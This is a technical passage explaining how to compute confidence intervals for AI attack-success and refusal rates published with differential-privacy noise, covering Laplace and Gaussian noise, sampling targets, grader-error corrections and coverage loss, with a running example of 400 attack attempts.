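# Confidence intervals for AI safety rates released under differential privacy

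## Safety rates from private logs and the noise that protects them

A safety rate is the share of attacks or harmful requests that an AI model gave in to, or the share it declined. Developers and outside evaluators publish such rates to show how well a model resists them. The rate often comes from a log that its holder cannot publish because it contains other people's conversations. Differential privacy, a mathematical standard that dates from 2006, lets the holder publish the rate anyway by first adding a random number to each count. This noise makes the rate slightly wrong, so the confidence interval, the range that shows how far off an estimate may be, has to allow for the extra error. The ordinary textbook interval does not. The size of the adjustment depends on what the publishers counted and how they added the noise.

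### Two rates and a log of 400 attempts

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts on a model that obtain the forbidden behaviour. An attempt might be a prompt that presents a request for malware as a school exercise. The refusal rate is the share of a stated class of requests that the model declines. A refusal rate of 10% is alarming if the requests are harmful but only annoying if they are harmless. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the launch article for a safety ranking of AI models, defines the refusal rate over harmful requests and combines it with a compliance rate on harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would otherwise rank first.

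Both rates are ratios of record counts, where a record is one attempt or one request in the log, with its yes-or-no outcome. Anthropic's guide *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) puts the same yes-or-no question at the centre of a safety evaluation: given this input, did the model do the right thing?

Take as a running example a log of 400 attack attempts, of which 40 succeeded. The attack success rate is 40/400, or 10%.

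### How an exact rate gives someone away

The records are sensitive. A refused request may concern the user's own thoughts of suicide, and the record of an attack attempt may name the customer whose account it came from. *CanaryBench* (2026), a study of leaks from summaries of chatbot conversations, warns that people who fear their questions might surface in published analytics may stop asking about immigration or discrimination law.

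The bare rate can leak too, though this is less obvious. Suppose the evaluator publishes 40 successes in 400 attempts on Monday. One tester then withdraws her only record, and on Tuesday the evaluator publishes 39 successes in 399. Anyone who knows who withdrew can subtract and learn that her attack worked, since Tuesday's figure would have been 40 in 399 if it had failed. Rounding does not help much here, because the two possible Tuesday rates differ even at one decimal place (9.8% and 10.0%).

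The leak can also occur with figures from a single date. *An American privacy emergency*, an open letter by Dwork and six co-signers, describes a fictional county with two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. A statistics office publishes staff totals only for pairs of firms: the two in each town, the two in each trade, and the two that are publicly owned, which are the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler. A reader who adds the brewing total to the publicly owned total and subtracts the South Bend total gets exactly twice the staff of the North Bend brewery, and can then work out the figures for the other three firms. A safety log broken down by model, week and type of attack gives the same kind of equations, in which the unknowns are the outcomes of individual people's attempts.

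### The guarantee

Random noise spoils this algebra. Differential privacy specifies how much noise is enough. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, give the standard definition. Call two logs neighbours if they differ by one protected unit. A release procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring logs x and x′ and every set E of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

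Whatever the evaluator publishes would have been almost as likely without any given person's record. ε (epsilon) limits how much the likelihood can differ. At ε = 1, no output can be more than e ≈ 2.72 times as likely under one log as under its neighbour, and at ε = 0.1 the limit is about 1.11 times. Smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, often one in a hundred thousand or less, and can be zero for some kinds of noise.

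The definition also limits how well anyone can test whether a particular record is in the data. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, expresses this limit in terms of the tester's two error rates: e^ε times one rate, plus the other, is at least 1 − δ. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, a tester whose two error rates are equal is wrong at least 27% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. At ε = 0.1, the minimum rises to 47.5%, so the release is almost useless to the tester.

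Cyffers also draws a comparison with an older survey method. Since 1965, researchers have asked embarrassing yes-or-no questions by letting respondents flip coins in private, so that each gives the true answer with probability 75% and the false one otherwise. This method has ε = ln 3, about 1.1, so the running example's ε = 1 is close to a level of protection that people have accepted in surveys for decades.

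The privacy unit is the data chosen to be protected as one unit. It can be one record or everything one person contributed, and the choice matters when someone appears in the log more than once. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026), for example, caps each user's contribution before adding noise. In the running example, each person has made one attempt, so the two units are the same.

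Differential privacy is useful in practice partly because its guarantees add up in a known way, a property called composition. If an evaluator makes two releases from the same log, each at ε = 1, together they satisfy ε = 2. The holder of a log can therefore set a privacy budget, which caps the total ε of all releases from that log. Older methods such as k-anonymity lack this property. K-anonymity ensures that every person in a table shares their visible traits with at least k − 1 others, but Cyffers points out that two k-anonymous releases of the same data can together single a person out.

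The other property is post-processing, which means that no calculation on a released noisy count can weaken the privacy guarantee unless it also uses the raw log. Evaluators and readers can divide the count by 400, round it, replace a negative value with zero, or build a confidence interval around it without any further loss of privacy.

### Laplace and Gaussian noise

To choose the noise, the publisher first calculates the sensitivity, which is the most that one privacy unit can change the released count. If one person's record changes from failure to success, the count of successes rises from 40 to 41, so the sensitivity is 1.

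The most common method adds noise drawn from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The distribution's scale, which sets its width, equals the sensitivity divided by ε. For a count with sensitivity 1, the noise z has density (ε/2)·exp(−ε|z|) and variance 2/ε².

This meets the definition. The density of a published value y is proportional to exp(−ε|y − 40|) if the true count is 40, and to exp(−ε|y − 41|) if it is 41. The distances from y to 40 and from y to 41 differ by at most 1, so the two densities differ by at most a factor of e^ε. This holds for every y, so δ is zero.

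At ε = 1, the noise has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.4 attempts, and 95% of draws fall within 3 of zero. If the draw is +1.7, the evaluator publishes 41.7 successes, and the noisy rate is 41.7/400, or 10.4%. The evaluator keeps the draw secret but publishes its distribution. Publishing the distribution does not weaken privacy, and outsiders need it to correct a confidence interval for the noise.

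The noise in the rate here has a standard deviation of 0.35 percentage points. At ε = 0.1, the standard deviation would be 3.5 points, more than a third of the rate.

In the example of the tester who withdrew, adding fresh noise of this kind to Monday's and Tuesday's success counts gives the difference between the published counts a standard deviation of 2, while the snoop wants to know whether the true difference is 1 or 0. The tester's record was only in Monday's count, so her guarantee stays at ε = 1. The 399 people who stayed in the log were in both counts, so by composition their guarantee weakens to ε = 2.

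Continuous Laplace noise gives attack counts with odd-looking fractions, and the way software rounds decimals can leak information. Liu and colleagues therefore use the discrete Laplace distribution, which yields only whole numbers. It produces the integer k with probability proportional to e^(−ε|k|). At ε = 1, its variance is 1.84, slightly below the continuous distribution's 2.

Gaussian noise comes from the familiar bell curve, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Its tails are thinner than an exponential's, so far from the centre the ratio between the two densities exceeds any fixed bound, and it needs a δ above zero to cover those rare outputs. For a count of sensitivity 1, the smallest permissible σ is the one that satisfies

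Φ(1/(2σ) − εσ) − e^ε · Φ(−1/(2σ) − εσ) = δ,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Solving this for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 gives σ ≈ 3.7, hence a variance of about 14, seven times that of Laplace noise at the same ε. Many textbooks print a simpler rule, σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, which has a proof only for ε below 1 and asks for more noise than necessary. For a single count, then, the Gaussian is a poor bargain. It pays off when a publisher releases many counts that one person can affect together, because the required σ grows with the square root of their number and the Laplace scale grows with the number itself.

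### Which logs count as neighbours

The definition speaks of logs that differ by one unit, and there are two common readings of "differ". They lead to different noise.

Under the replace-one definition, neighbouring logs have the same length and differ in the contents of one record, so the total is public. This suits an evaluator who decided in advance to collect 400 attempts and disclosed that number. The evaluator adds noise only to the count of 40, then divides the result by exactly 400 to get the rate.

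Under the add-or-remove definition, which Liu and colleagues use, two logs are neighbours if one has a single record that the other lacks. The total therefore differs between neighbours and is private too. This definition usually suits a log of user traffic, since even the fact that someone used the service may be sensitive. The evaluator has to add noise to two counts, and successes and failures are a better choice than successes and the total. Each record is either a success or a failure, so adding one changes the two counts by 1 altogether, and Laplace noise of scale 1/ε on each is enough. If the evaluator releases successes and the total instead, a successful attempt adds to both counts, so the combined sensitivity is 2 and the noise scale on each count doubles.

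With the good pair, noise of +1.7 on the successes and −0.9 on the failures gives counts of 41.7 and 359.1. The noisy total is 400.8 and the rate is again 10.4%. An error of one attempt barely changes the rate when the denominator is 400, but it would matter in a log of 20.

Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a procedure with ε = 1 under the add-or-remove reading guarantees only ε = 2 under the replace-one reading. If a publisher states "ε = 1" without saying which reading it used, readers can't tell how much noise the rate contains.

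### A denominator that is itself a secret

To calculate a refusal rate from user traffic, a person or program must first decide which requests were harmful, because the number of harmful requests is the denominator. An attack success rate doesn't need this step because its denominator is the number of attacks deliberately attempted.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude label its own conversations. After each response, the system appends a short instruction, and Claude states whether the conversation involved a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involved and whether Claude refused. The labels for Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The denominator, the number of "harmful requests", is thus a count of labels on private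 conversations, so it may change if one user's conversation changes.

No one can guess the denominator from the volume of traffic either. *RAW* (2026), a study of refusals in public chat logs, sorted conversations from the LMSYS-Chat-1M collection by model and counted those it judged risky. It found 2,207 among 21,586 conversations with Vicuna-13b (10%) and 7,754 among 22,685 with Vicuna-33b (34%).

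So the denominator needs noise even when total traffic is public. The natural counts to release are the harmful requests the model refused and those it answered. Under add-or-remove, one record changes at most one of these counts, by 1, so the sensitivity is 1. Under replace-one, replacing a refused request with an answered one changes both counts by 1, so the sensitivity is 2.

| Rate | Neighbouring logs | Counts that get noise | Sensitivity | Laplace scale at ε = 1 |
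|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, total public | replace one record | successes | 1 | 1 |
| Attack success, total private | add or remove one record | successes, failures | 1 | 1 on each |
| Refusal, traffic volume private | add or remove one record | refused, answered | 1 | 1 on each |
| Refusal, traffic volume public | replace one record | refused, answered | 2 | 2 on each |

### What the noise leaves exposed

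Differential privacy hides the contribution of a single unit but not what the units have in common, and this limit is important for safety data.

Suppose a reader knows that a colleague tried the attack in the running example. From a published rate of about 10%, the reader infers that the colleague had roughly a one-in-ten chance of success. The other 399 records would support that inference just as well if the colleague had stayed out of the log, so nothing has leaked under the definition of differential privacy. The colleague may still object to the inference. Cyffers concedes that whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who receives it and under what conditions, and that no single privacy number captures this.

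Noise also cannot hide a working attack method. If an evaluator publishes a noisy success rate of 90% for a named jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards), every reader learns that the jailbreak works. Noise of one or two attempts in 400 doesn't conceal this, and enough noise to conceal it would ruin the statistic. Noise doesn't protect company secrets either. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish all of its safety-relevant information because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. A developer that needs to keep a fact secret for such reasons has to withhold the rate that reveals it or show the rate to fewer people.

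The guarantee also assumes that whoever holds the log, and so sees every raw record, is honest and careful. A developer can calibrate the noise correctly but still add it to an incorrect count of refusals.

### Suppression, enclaves and encryption

The traditional alternative to noise is suppression, which means leaving out small numbers. An evaluator might break the 40 successes down by five types of attack and blank any cell below 5. If the blank cell holds 3 successes and the other four add up to 37, a reader who has the total of 40 can find the missing number by subtraction. The evaluator can prevent this by blanking a second cell, but then has to check every other table from the same log for equations like those in the brewery case. Suppression does help anyone who wants a confidence interval, because the numbers still published are exact. The US Department of Commerce's *Disclosure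 Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) forbids noise in statistics from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, makes coarser figures the preferred method and allows suppression as a last resort. The order, issued in June, does not bind AI companies.

Secure enclaves, sealed parts of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read, solve a different problem. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports a trial in which outside bodies tested a Google model on confidential prompts inside an enclave. The testers never saw the model's weights and Google DeepMind never saw the prompts or responses, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, an account by OpenMined, whose software coordinated the trial. Encrypted auditing has a similar aim. *When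 Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets an outside auditor score an AI agent's proposed actions while the data stay encrypted, at about 0.18 seconds per score in a typical configuration. The auditor learns neither the user's task nor the agent's history.

Both techniques protect the inputs during computation, but if the evaluator publishes an exact rate on Monday and again on Tuesday, the subtraction still works. Enclaves and noise therefore complement each other. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* presents a system that reads transcripts inside enclaves and releases only differentially private aggregates. Conference slides on the same system, published by USENIX, show analysts receiving capped and noised counts, with ε = 1 per user for one stage of the process.

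### Clio, Urania and the missing safety rate

Companies already publish statistics from private chatbot conversations, mostly about what people use the chatbots for. The best-documented system is Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. A language model is instructed to summarize each conversation without identifying details. An algorithm groups similar conversations into clusters and drops small ones, such as those with fewer than 50 conversations. A second model writes a summary of each remaining cluster, and a third grades these cluster summaries for privacy on a scale of 1 to 5. In August 2026 Anthropic presented a pilot that opened the system to outside researchers.

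None of these steps has a provable guarantee. The protection depends on how well language models follow instructions, and Clio's designers wrote that formal guarantees are hard to apply to rich text. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that the layered protections can fail, using a local copy of the system and synthetic medical chats. Anthropic, when told of the weakness, acknowledged the risk from such attacks and listed mitigations it was exploring, such as better filtering of sensitive content. In the August pilot, it also had outsiders audit the system's privacy, and they could not reidentify any user. Annamalai and colleagues do not think the audit adequately rules out their attack.

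Urania, the system of Liu and colleagues at Google, rebuilds a simplified version of this pipeline under differential privacy. A private clustering algorithm finds the cluster centres. The system then adds discrete Laplace noise to the cluster sizes and skips any cluster whose noisy size falls below a threshold. Within each remaining cluster, a language model picks at most five keywords per sampled conversation from a fixed list. This cap bounds the sensitivity of the keyword counts, which also receive noise. Only the keywords with the highest noisy counts go to the model that writes the summary, so the summary is post-processing and adds nothing to ε. The three noisy stages compose, so the total ε is the sum of their ε values. The privacy guarantee holds even if a language model makes mistakes, though the summaries may be bad.

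The closest thing to a noisy safety rate comes from the same system, Urania. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) ran it on 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. A language model answered 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether the user asked to remove an object, and the paper reports the percentage of "yes" answers for each of roughly 800 clusters. The total privacy loss for all the statistics is at most ε = 0.04. If one of the questions were "did the model refuse?" and the clusters were of harmful requests, the percentages for that question would be refusal rates.

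A budget this strict would not suit a small log. At ε = 0.04, Laplace noise on a single count has a standard deviation of 35, nearly as large as the 40 successes in the running example.

A brief search in December 2026 found no developer or evaluator that publishes attack success rates or refusal rates with differentially private noise. The tools and data for doing so exist. Google has a system for releasing statistics with this noise, and Anthropic's self-assessment already records whether the request in each conversation looked harmful and whether Claude refused it.

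## What the interval is meant to cover

A published attack success rate of 10.4% estimates two quantities. One is the exact rate in the log, 40/400, which only the evaluator knows. The other is the underlying rate, the share of attempts that would succeed if testers kept drawing them from the same source. The published figure differs from the log's rate only because of privacy noise, but it differs from the underlying rate because of sampling error as well. In the running example, this makes the interval for the underlying rate four times as wide as the interval for the log's rate.

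### The log's own rate and the underlying rate

Du, Foot and colleagues (2020) warn in *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals* that "confidence interval" can have two meanings in work on privacy. An interval for the sample mean, which is the rate in the log itself when outcomes are yes-or-no, accounts only for the privacy noise. Practitioners often use this kind of interval, though academic papers rarely discuss it. Du and colleagues build intervals for the population mean, which account for both privacy noise and sampling error.

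Sun, Dong and Yi (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Private Query Processing*, instead treat the data as fixed, so the interval is meant to cover the exact value computed from that data. One of their examples is a company's average share price over the past five years. They argue that daily prices are not independent draws from a distribution, so the average does not describe a wider population. Without the privacy requirement, an analyst could publish the exact average and would not need an interval.

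For a count with Laplace noise, Sun and colleagues' interval is the published count plus or minus (sensitivity/ε) · ln(1/β), where β is the acceptable chance of missing the true count. With sensitivity 1, the noise exceeds t in size with probability e^(−εt), which is 5% when t = ln(20)/ε, or about 3.0/ε. At ε = 1, the half-width is 3.0 successes, or 0.75 percentage points. If the published count is 41.7, the interval for the log's rate runs from 9.7% to 11.2%. Medians are harder because the efficient methods use noise whose scale depends on the private data, so an interval proportional to that scale would leak information about them.

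For the underlying rate, the variances of the two errors add. Sampling error gives the count a variance of 400 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 36, and the noise adds 2, so the half-width is 1.96 × √38 ≈ 12.1 successes, or 3.0 points. A reader who has only the published 10.4% and uses it in the formula gets 3.1 points and an interval from 7.4% to 13.5%. The noise has little effect here, since the inflation factor R, the corrected width divided by the uncorrected one, is 1.03. At ε = 0.1 the noise dominates, and the half-widths are 7.5 points for the log's rate and about 7.9 for the underlying rate.

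At ε = 1, however, confusing the two targets leads to serious errors. The interval of ±0.75 points contains the underlying rate only about 37% of the time. The interval of ±3.0 points almost always contains the log's own rate, but it is four times as wide as necessary for that target.

### What the 95% refers to

Coverage is the probability that an interval method captures its target. A method is valid at the 95% level if its coverage is at least 95% whatever the true value happens to be. Write M(x) for the noisy release from a log x, and c for the method that turns the release into an interval. For the log's own rate r(x), validity means

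Pr[r(x) ∈ c(M(x))] ≥ 0.95 for every log x,

where only the noise is random. For the underlying rate p, it means

Pr[p ∈ c(M(X))] ≥ 0.95 for every p from 0 to 1,

where the log X is random too.

Under the first condition, if the log of 40 successes stays fixed and the noise is drawn 1,000 times, about 950 of the resulting intervals should contain 10%. Under the second, if 1,000 new logs of 400 attempts each are collected and fresh noise is added to each, about 950 of the intervals should contain the underlying rate. Redrawing the noise for a single log can't test the second condition, because if that log had 60 successes by chance when the underlying rate was 10%, the interval would miss that rate on nearly every draw.

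The 95% is therefore a property of the method. Any particular published interval either contains the target or does not. The words "for every" also matter, because a method can have good coverage at a rate of 50% and poor coverage at 1%. Coverage above 95% is not an error, but Du and colleagues point out that it usually leaves room for a shorter interval.

### All of last week's traffic

Suppose the 400 records are all the attacks that users attempted last week. If a regulator wants to know what happened that week, the log is complete, so there is no sampling error and ±0.75 points is right. A developer who wants to know how the model will perform next week needs at least ±3.0 points.

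Even the wider interval depends on treating last week as a random draw from a collection of possible weeks, which it was not. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) have the same difficulty in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* with a test made of the most recent problems on a coding website, which they call "a census of one window". The ±3.0 points allow for chance differences between attempts of the same kind, but not for the spread of a new jailbreak or a change in who uses the service.

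In an intermediate case, the log is a random 400 of the 1,000 attempts that users made last week, and the target is last week's rate. The sampling variance is then about 60% of its usual value, because the log leaves out 60% of the attempts, and the half-width is 2.4 points.

### A fixed benchmark

Now suppose the 400 attempts are a fixed list of prompts, each run once. *New Report* (2026) summarises guidance on evaluation statistics from NIST, the US standards agency. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the listed prompts, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar prompts. Each needs its own interval, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

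Anyone who repeated the evaluation would use the same prompts, so the only randomness comes from the model, which may refuse a prompt on one run and comply on the next. The spread in difficulty between prompts is therefore not sampling error (Ye, 2026, *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*).

This can make a large difference. Suppose 30 of the prompts always succeed, 350 never do and 20 succeed half the time. The expected count is still 40, but only the outcomes of the 20 uncertain prompts vary, so the sampling variance is 20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5 instead of 36. The privacy noise adds 2, which brings the total variance to 7 and the half-width to 1.3 points. Privacy noise makes up 2/7 of the variance, compared with 2/38 before, so ignoring it causes a larger error on a fixed benchmark.

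The ordinary binomial variance is never too small for a fixed list, but it may be far too large. Zhou and colleagues measured the excess by running 16 models five times on each of 99 coding problems, with two versions of the instructions. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. An interval that treated all the runs as independent was typically about twice as wide as necessary for the fixed problems and about half as wide as necessary for new ones.

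An evaluator has to run prompts more than once to measure how much outcomes vary within a prompt. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs were enough. But if the privacy unit is the person who wrote the prompt, repeated runs let one person change the count by more than 1, so the release needs more noise.

### Prompts that worked before

Red teams often keep the prompts that succeed and reuse them. From the list above, a team would keep the 30 reliable prompts and about 10 of the 20 uncertain ones. These 40 prompts have a 100% success rate in the run that selected them, because only successful prompts were kept. A fresh run of them on the same model would give about 35 successes, or 88%. The rate over the original list is still 10%.

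An interval around the fresh result can be valid for those 40 prompts, but it does not apply to ordinary attempts. An interval around the 100% is not valid even for those prompts, because the team used the same outcomes to choose and score them.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, recommend that evaluators define the target before they measure it, by specifying a distribution of attack goals, a criterion for success and the conditions of the attack. To show what can go wrong without such a definition, they examine a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts, on which models complied between 31% and 52% of the time without any jailbreak. Many of the prompts were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged only one of the ten prompts in the political activities category a clear violation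 of OpenAI's policy.

Selection can also happen after the attack, if an evaluator counts a prompt as successful when any of its many responses is harmful. A prompt that works on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. One study used 392 tries per prompt for its own method and a single response for the rival method.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Poorly chosen prompts and graders that misjudge outcomes move the centre of an interval away from the intended target. Privacy noise has a mean of zero, so correcting for it widens the interval without moving its centre.

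Evaluators commonly use an automated grader, often a language model, to decide whether each attack succeeded. Suppose the true rate is 5%, so that 20 of the 400 attempts really succeed. The grader catches 90% of the successes, which is 18, and wrongly flags 5% of the 380 failures, which is another 19. The evaluator reports 37/400, or 9.25%, and more than half of the flagged attempts are false alarms. In symbols, if t is the grader's true-positive rate, f its false-positive rate and θ the true success rate, the expected flagged rate is

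q = t·θ + f·(1 − θ).

An interval that fully accounts for sampling error and privacy noise at ε = 1 is 9.25% ± 2.9 points, or 6.3% to 12.2%, which excludes the true rate of 5%. Over many such logs, intervals built this way would contain 5% about 15% of the time. With ten times as many attempts, the half-width would shrink to 0.9 points around the same wrong centre, and coverage would drop to almost zero.

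The standard remedy, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, solves the equation for θ:

θ = (q − f)/(t − f).

In this example, the formula gives (9.25 − 5)/(90 − 5) = 5%. As *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes, it assumes that the grader does better than random guessing, so t exceeds f. If t and f are public, the correction uses no additional privacy budget, because it only post-processes the noisy rate. Applying the same formula to the interval's endpoints gives 1.6% and 8.4%.

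### Estimating the grader's error rates

In practice, evaluators have to estimate t and f from attempts that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty of its own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − θ)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ²·t(1 − t)/m₁] / (t − f)²,

where n is the number of graded attempts, m₀ the number of human-labelled failures and m₁ the number of human-labelled successes. For a noisy rate with a public total, the privacy noise adds 2/(εn)² inside the square brackets. Lee and colleagues simulated a grader with t = 0.9 and f = 0.3. The interval around the raw flagged rate had almost no coverage at most true rates, while the corrected interval, with small-sample adjustments, stayed close to 95%.

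The added uncertainty can be large when successes are rare. Suppose people label 200 further attempts from the same source and find 10 successes and 190 failures. The testers involved have agreed to exact publication, so these labels need no noise. The evaluator could use the labels to correct the grader's flagged rate, or estimate the success rate from the labels alone. A third option is PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference. It starts from the success rate among the human labels and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the grader's flagged rates in the log and in the labelled set.

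| Method | Half-width around 5% | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 5.0 points | the grader has the same error rates in both sets |
| Human labels alone | 3.0 points | the labelled attempts are a random sample from the same source |
| PPI++ | 2.6 points | the labelled attempts are a random sample from the same source |

The classical correction gives the widest interval here, mainly because a small error in f shifts the estimate for all the failures. This is consistent with the published comparisons. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on human preference votes between chatbots and found that human labels alone gave a lower variance than any of the graders, though a grader did better on an easier benchmark. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), as cited in Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), found that PPI++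 is more efficient than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

The argument for the older method, the Rogan–Gladen correction, is that it can work when the labelled set is not a random sample, and labelled sets seldom are. To learn how a grader errs, an evaluator may collect 100 successes and 100 failures. The success rate in that set is 50% by design, so the human labels alone can't be used to estimate the true rate, and Lee and colleagues show that ordinary prediction-powered inference is biased too. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works, with a half-width of 5.9 points, as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both sets. If the labelled attempts come from the private log, the estimates of t and f also reveal information about private records, so they have to share the privacy budget.

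That condition about equal error rates often fails when evaluators reuse a grader's error rates for another model. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%. The grader is right 80% of the time on each, but its mix of false positives and false negatives differs, so the reported rates are 46% and 60%. Fiedler tracks the difference J = t − f, because the correction divides by it. In a case study where a grader marked answers to biology questions, J was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for another. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies errors by about 11. Using one model's calibration for both reversed the sign of a comparison in that study, and the interval excluded the true difference. Fiedler advises evaluators to report J for each model and the difference between models.

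The correction also fails if the grader flags no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader for customer-service-style transaction agents that detected only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. It flagged no failures in one batch, and without human labels that result puts no upper limit on the true failure rate.

When a developer has to show that a rate is below a limit, *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit into a pass mark for the flagged rate. With this grader, a limit of 10% on true successes corresponds to a flagged rate of 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.10 = 13.5%. Allowing for sampling error and privacy noise, and accepting a 5% risk of passing an unsafe model, lowers the pass mark to 10.6% if t and f are known exactly, or 9.5% if they are estimated from the 200 random labels. The example's 9.25% passes in both cases, but a model with a true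 rate of 6% and a flagged rate of 10.1% passes only if t and f are known exactly.

Some evaluators treat the corrected figure with caution. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) did not use its corrected difference between two conditions as a headline result, because the interval included zero once it allowed for uncertainty in the grader's error rates. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, uses a grader that flags too much. It reports the uncorrected estimate as a main result and the corrected one as a check on how much the grader's errors might matter. An evaluator with a private log can publish the noisy flagged count and the grader's error rates, so that readers can make the same check by redoing the correction with other values of t and f.

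## How far an interval that ignores the noise falls short

An analyst who treats a noisy count as exact computes the textbook interval, p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the rate and N is the number of records. For the running example, with N = 400 and p = 10%, this gives ±2.9 points at every ε, because ε does not appear in the formula. *Privacy-Preserving Inference on the Ratio of Two Gaussians Using Sums* (Miao and Li, 2022) reports that analysts often do this. In this example, the mistake hardly matters at ε = 1, but at ε = 0.1 the interval misses the underlying rate more than a third of the time.

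### The inflation factor

The previous section added the sampling variance and the noise variance for the running example. For any public total N, with Laplace noise on the success count, the general formula is:

variance of the noisy count = Np(1 − p) + 2/ε².

Dividing by N² gives p(1 − p)/N + 2/(N²ε²), which is the variance of a noisy proportion in Kao and Reiter (2026), in *Interval Estimation for Binomial Proportions Under Differential Privacy*. The textbook interval uses only the first term. The inflation factor is the square root of the whole sum divided by that term:

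R = √(1 + 2/(ε²Np(1 − p))).

In the running example, Np(1 − p) is 36, so R rises from 1.03 at ε = 1 to 1.11 at ε = 0.5 and 2.56 at ε = 0.1.

For other kinds of noise, the variance of that noise replaces 2/ε². Gaussian noise at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 has a variance of about 14, which raises R from 1.03 to 1.18. *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Relative Risk and Odds Ratio* (2026) compared the two kinds of noise at this δ for two statistics that contrast the rates of two groups. The Gaussian intervals were consistently wider.

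The sampling variance also depends on the target. It was 5 instead of 36 for the fixed list of prompts in the previous section, so R at ε = 1 is √(7/5), or 1.18, even with Laplace noise. The log's own rate has no sampling error, so R does not apply to it.

### From the inflation factor to coverage

Let s be the sampling standard deviation of the rate. The uncorrected interval extends 1.96·s on either side of the published rate, but the published rate's actual standard deviation is R·s. The interval therefore contains the underlying rate only when the published rate is within 1.96/R actual standard deviations of it.

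Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below z. The probability that it falls within z of zero is 2Φ(z) − 1, which is 95% at z = 1.96. The uncorrected interval's coverage is thus approximately

2Φ(1.96/R) − 1.

At ε = 0.1, 1.96/2.56 is 0.77, Φ(0.77) is 0.78, and the coverage comes to about 56%.

| ε | Noise variance | R | Coverage by the formula | Coverage allowing for the Laplace shape |
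|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.03 | 94% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 1.11 | 92% | 92% |
| 0.2 | 50 | 1.55 | 80% | 81% |
| 0.1 | 200 | 2.56 | 56% | 63% |

The last two columns differ because the formula treats the total error as bell-shaped. Laplace noise has a sharper peak than a bell curve of the same variance, so more of its draws are small enough that the narrow interval still contains the true rate. It also has longer tails, so the misses tend to be larger. Because of these tails, an interval with full 95% coverage at ε = 0.1 has to be about 2.7 times as wide as the textbook one, slightly more than R. This gives the half-width of 7.9 points in the previous section.

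An interval for a rate with a public total is still centred correctly on average, because the noise enters only the numerator. Intervals for other statistics can be both too narrow and centred in the wrong place. *Transparent Privacy is Principled Privacy* (2020) fitted a straight line to ten simulated records with Laplace noise at ε = 0.25 on both variables. The noise biased the estimated slope towards zero, and the uncorrected 95% regions rarely contained the true values. In a larger example with 500 records, coverage fell towards zero as the noise in the explanatory variable grew. The slope is a ratio with noise in its denominator, and the effect of that noise does not average out. A safety rate with a private total has a milder version of this problem, which the formula correction has to account for.

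The same paper proves that an analyst can be sure of getting correct answers from noisy data only by using the true noise distribution. For instance, a reader who knows that ε = 0.1 but assumes a sensitivity of 1 when it is 2 will calculate a noise variance of 200 instead of 800. In the running example, that reader will compute an R of 2.6 instead of 4.8.

### How many records make the noise negligible

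Someone planning an evaluation can turn the formula round and ask how large the log must be for the correction to be unimportant. R stays below 1.05, so that the correction widens the interval by less than 5%, when 2/(ε²Np(1 − p)) is below 1.05² − 1 = 0.1025. That happens when

Np(1 − p) > 19.5/ε².

At this threshold, the uncorrected interval still has about 93.8% coverage. The running example has a value of 36, so it passes at ε = 1, where the threshold is 19.5, and fails at ε = 0.5, where the threshold is 78. A log of this size and rate passes only if ε is at least 0.74.

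The table gives the approximate number of records that the rule requires.

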